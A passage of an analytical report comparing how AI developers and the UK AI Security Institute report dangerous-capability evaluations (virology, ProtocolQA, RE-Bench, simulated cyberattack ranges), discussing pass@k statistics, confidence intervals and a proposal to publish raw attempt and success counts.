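In virology, the format of the questions seems to matter more than how often the developer asked them. OpenAI and Anthropic both used troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, but OpenAI gives the human experts' average as 40% and Anthropic gives 22.1%, so the two versions almost certainly differ in their questions or scoring. GPT-4.5 scored 56%, which is 1.4 times the expert average OpenAI gives, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 36%, which is 1.6 times the average Anthropic gives. Neither developer stated a rule for combining attempts, but voting typically adds only a few points, so the 18-point difference between the human baselines is a bigger obstacle to comparing the scores.

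The same is true of ProtocolQA, where OpenAI's scores fell from 81% for o1-preview to 24% for o1 when the company switched from multiple choice to free text. OpenAI still used the free-text version for GPT-5.5, while Google DeepMind reports average accuracy on the multiple-choice version. Comparing the two companies' scores would make OpenAI's models look much worse than they are. The 2024 scores from OpenAI and US AISI are easier to compare because both used multiple choice, but only OpenAI reported a score based on a vote across attempts.

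Google DeepMind's RE-Bench chart is safe for comparing Gemini 2.5 with Gemini 3 Pro, since each model's result represents 16 two-hour attempts. It is less safe for comparing the models with the human results, which come from the original RE-Bench study, because taking the best of 16 attempts raises a model's score. If a model's scores on a task follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, the best of 16 attempts will average 0.35 above the mean, so a model that typically reaches 0.65 would appear to match the task creator's score of 1. Using the best attempt is a cautious way to rule out a capability, but a poor guide to how a typical attempt compares with a person's work.

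Anthropic usually reports the best of 30 runs on its own AI research tasks. If scores follow the same bell curve, the best of 30 is only 0.06 higher than the best of 16. On graded tasks, the difference between two large numbers of attempts matters much less than whether a lab reports its best run or its average.

### Raw counts from the UK institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) avoids most of these problems on The Last Ones, its 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, by publishing its numbers of attempts and successes. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 successes in 10 attempts for a newer version of Mythos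 Preview and 3 in 10 for GPT-5.5.

A reader can calculate pass@k from counts like these for any k up to ten, using the standard estimator. The table gives exact 95% intervals for the success rate per attempt.

| Model | Completed | 95% interval | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | 30% | 53% | 92% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% | 60% | 87% | 100% |
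| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | 30% | 53% | 92% |

The newer Mythos Preview leads by 30 percentage points at pass@1 and by 8 at pass@5.

The intervals are very wide. If two equally good models made ten attempts each and succeeded nine times in total, the successes would split at least as unevenly as 6 and 3 about 37% of the time. To distinguish a 30% success rate from a 60% one with reasonable confidence, AISI would need about 40 attempts with each model. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, AISI's other simulated network, in 3 of 10 attempts, while Epoch notes that every other model had failed all ten. This adds to the evidence that the newer version is better, but ten attempts at one attack aren't enough to establish that on their own.

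GPT-5.5's published results show how much small counts vary. OpenAI's card gives 1 completion in 10 attempts at The Last Ones, Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports 2 in 10, and AISI's May post gives 3 in 10. The differences could reflect new runs, a different model version or a second review of the transcripts. They could also be chance, because a model with a 20% success rate succeeds one, two or three times in ten attempts 77% of the time.

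Even the ranking on AISI's expert-level CTFs differs between sources. OpenAI's card had GPT-5.5 second at pass@1 with 66.7%, while Digital Watch has it first with 71.4%, ahead of Mythos Preview's 68.6%. Neither ranking is strong evidence of which model is more capable. The Decoder's headline, *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, is a better summary. The article describes a chart in which both models average about 22 steps on The Last Ones, though the chart used the earlier version of Mythos Preview. Epoch thinks some of the later disagreement over whether Mythos Preview was ahead arose because people were comparing GPT-5.5 with different versions of Mythos Preview.

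AISI's reports also show how to change the number of attempts safely. On its easier CTFs, AISI averaged 10 runs for models up to Claude Opus 4 and 5 runs from GPT-5 onwards. Because it reports averages, halving the runs made the newer scores noisier but not systematically lower.

The shading in its charts for The Last Ones does still depend on the number of runs, because it covers the range between each model's worst and best run. Some models had ten runs at the full token limit and others had five, and a range from ten runs will usually be wider even if the models are equally consistent.

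### Changing the rules without losing the comparison

Developers have good reasons to change their testing methods over time. Google DeepMind wants to measure its newest models as accurately as possible, and Anthropic wants its tests to represent a motivated attacker. A tester who still used the 15-step attempts of 2024 would badly underestimate a current model's capabilities.

To compare models over time, AISI limits every model to 2.5 million tokens per task when it estimates the length of cyber task that models can complete. It says this limit understates what the newest models can do. On its simulated networks, it lets models use up to 100 million tokens. Keeping the limit fixed in one measure and letting it grow in another seems better than choosing one approach, provided that nobody mistakes results under the fixed limit for the most a model can do.

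Rerunning an older model under the new rules also keeps the results in a series comparable. Anthropic did this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in October 2025, which is why its comparison with Sonnet 4.5 is sound. Rerunning can be expensive on a large test. Thirty trials of one CyberGym task cost Anthropic about $45, so all 1,507 tasks would cost about $68,000 per model. The expense is much easier to justify on a test of 12 or 40 challenges.

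Calls for common rules have been piecemeal. The outside reviewers of gpt-oss got OpenAI to plot scores against the number of trials. Cheng and colleagues ask for more high-quality public benchmarks, which would give developers the same tasks but not necessarily the same rule for attempts. Princeton HAL has a column for the number of runs, which is a small reporting standard. Without a shared standard, Epoch had to ask Irregular whether its scores were comparable across developers, and it couldn't confirm any details of another security company's test.

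The most useful common rule would be to publish the number of attempts and successes for each task, and the limits on each attempt. Developers wouldn't have to agree on the right k, and they could keep raising the number of attempts as models improve. They could also keep the tasks secret by numbering them instead of describing them. For Gemini 3 Pro's hard cyber challenges, the full record would be 12 success counts, each between 0 and 75.
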